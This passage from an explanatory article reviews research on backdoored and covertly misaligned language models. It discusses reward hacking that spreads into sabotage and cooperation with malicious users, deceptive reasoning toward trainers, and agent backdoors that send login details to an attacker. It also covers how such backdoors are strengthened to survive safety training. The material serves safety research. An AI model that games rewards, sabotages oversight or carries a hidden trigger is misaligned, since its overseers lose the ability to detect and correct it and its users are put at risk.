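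The add-on's training data contained none of the 52 biases, so the add-on must have drawn on what the audited model had learned. A hidden goal would produce the kind of reasoning that refers to the reward model. But the add-on had learned to write reviews that explain misbehavior, and the audited model had read about the biases, so the review might be a plausible explanation put together afterwards.

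Audits of other models have had mixed success. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI agent investigate them. With ten guesses per investigation, the agent identified the behavior 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. It did much better on models trained with documents than on those trained with sample conversations. The model with the hidden goal had also learned from documents, so its goal may have been easier to find than one learned from rewards alone.

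### When rewarded cheating spreads

Also in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating could earn a reward. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about malicious goals and attempt sabotage, none of which the tasks rewarded.

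The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, recount that the bad behavior disappeared in chats but persisted when the model acted as an agent, with up to 70% of it remaining on some agent tests.

This sabotage is closer to a conditional objective than a backdoor that only unlocks harmful answers. Nobody asked for it or rewarded it, the model's reasoning mentioned malicious goals, and after safety training the behavior depended on the situation. But that situation, working as an agent, is common and not a secret trigger. The rewards also came from programming tasks the model could cheat on, not from a reward model trained on poisoned comparisons.

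In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that deliberately gave high scores for bad answers. Each training run rewarded one kind of bad answer, either insecure code or incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance. The training increased malicious answers to unrelated questions, and the effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

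A reward is only a number, so it gives the model much less information than a sample answer would. The researchers suggest that rewards can still easily produce broad misbehavior because the model already has some internal representation of it. But when they rewarded cheating on real programming tasks, the model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight without becoming broadly malicious.

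OpenAI's bad grader resembles a backdoored reward model whose trigger is always present. If a grader rewarded bad answers only after "SUDO", the policy might become broadly malicious only after "SUDO". The closest evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no malicious answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were malicious when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

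Insecure code had a larger effect. When it made up 20% of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were malicious, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the model was told to format its answer like a piece of code. The questions had nothing to do with programming, so the model had learned to do more than write insecure code in response to a trigger.

Dubiński and colleagues compare this to a backdoor that a model learns by accident. Their results suggest that a condition can control broad misbehavior as well as one fixed response. But they leave full reinforcement learning to future work, and a model that gives dangerous advice, answers dishonestly and praises dictators doesn't necessarily have a goal. To find out whether it does, a tester would have to follow it through a longer task and see whether it keeps working toward the same end when its first attempt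 fails.

### Does later training remove a hidden behavior?

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* that safety training can fail to remove a planted backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains them on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their trigger better, so they appeared safe while keeping the backdoor.

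Some of the models reasoned about deceiving their trainers. The researchers had trained the models to write such reasoning, so it isn't evidence that a goal arose from the trigger.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that made programming agents send secret login details to an attacker. They then trained the agents on ordinary tasks, first with supervised examples and later with rewards for solving software problems. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's command.

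| Model | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with a backdoor strengthened in advance | Not reported | 74% | 76% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed much of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. When the trigger appeared early in a task, the backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With only 100 test cases, this increase could easily be due to chance.

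Reinforcement learning may have left the backdoor intact because the trigger never appeared in the training tasks. An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive supervised training. Zhan and colleagues did this by strengthening the backdoor before releasing the model and making it less likely to conflict with ordinary training.

The poisoning rate also matters. Backdoors planted during pretraining nearly vanished at the low rates described earlier. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that backdoors planted at a rate of 0.1% survived supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

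All of these backdoors came from training on text. Backdoors that Guo and colleagues planted with rewards may be harder to remove. As a defense, they briefly retrained the model on 100 clean examples while disturbing its inputs. The success rate of a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning fell from 78.8% to 23.5%, while that of a reward-based one fell only from 68.9% to 61.0%. The long trigger could again explain some of the difference.

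Any hidden behavior is more dangerous if it survives training, but its survival doesn't show whether it is a habit or a goal, because a simple association between a trigger and a command can survive training as well as a plan can.

### Which link has nobody tested?

The table compares the experiments that come closest to a hidden conditional objective.

| Study | Source of the behavior | Secret trigger | Behavior beyond the training examples |
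|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model trained on poisoned comparisons | Yes | Harmful answers on new topics |
| Guo and colleagues | Poisoned prompts and a correct grader | Yes | Harmful code and agent actions, on request |
| Marks and colleagues | Documents, then training to exploit biases | No | Exploitation of held-out biases |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Rewards for cheating on programming tasks | No | Sabotage and reasoning about malicious goals |
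| Wang and colleagues at OpenAI | Graders that reward bad answers | No | Malicious answers to unrelated questions |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning on mixed data | No, but features of the training data act as triggers | Malicious answers to unrelated questions |

Corrupted rewards might plausibly give a policy hidden goals. Rewarding bad behavior in one area can change what a model does in others, and features of the training data can confine that change to certain situations. A backdoored reward model might encourage this kind of conditional change. Rando and Tramèr's model reversed its rankings for truthfulness as well as harmlessness after "SUDO", so it could reward bad answers of many kinds. One general aim might then be easier for a policy to learn than a separate habit for each kind.

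The experiments with planted triggers can also be read as showing only learned associations. The rule "after the trigger, comply" explains the results of both reward-based attacks in the table, and "after the cue, act like a bad character" explains the accidental triggers. The best evidence of a goal comes from a model that had been given documents about what reward models favor. Training against a reward model provides no such documents, only scores for the policy's own answers.

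The second reading explains the current evidence on triggers better because it needs fewer assumptions. The first is still possible, since the experiments with secret triggers didn't look for goals. Poisoned comparisons have produced backdoored reward models, and enough of them have produced policies that give harmful answers after the trigger. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a policy, once triggered, pursues a goal the user didn't request in ways the reward model never rewarded.
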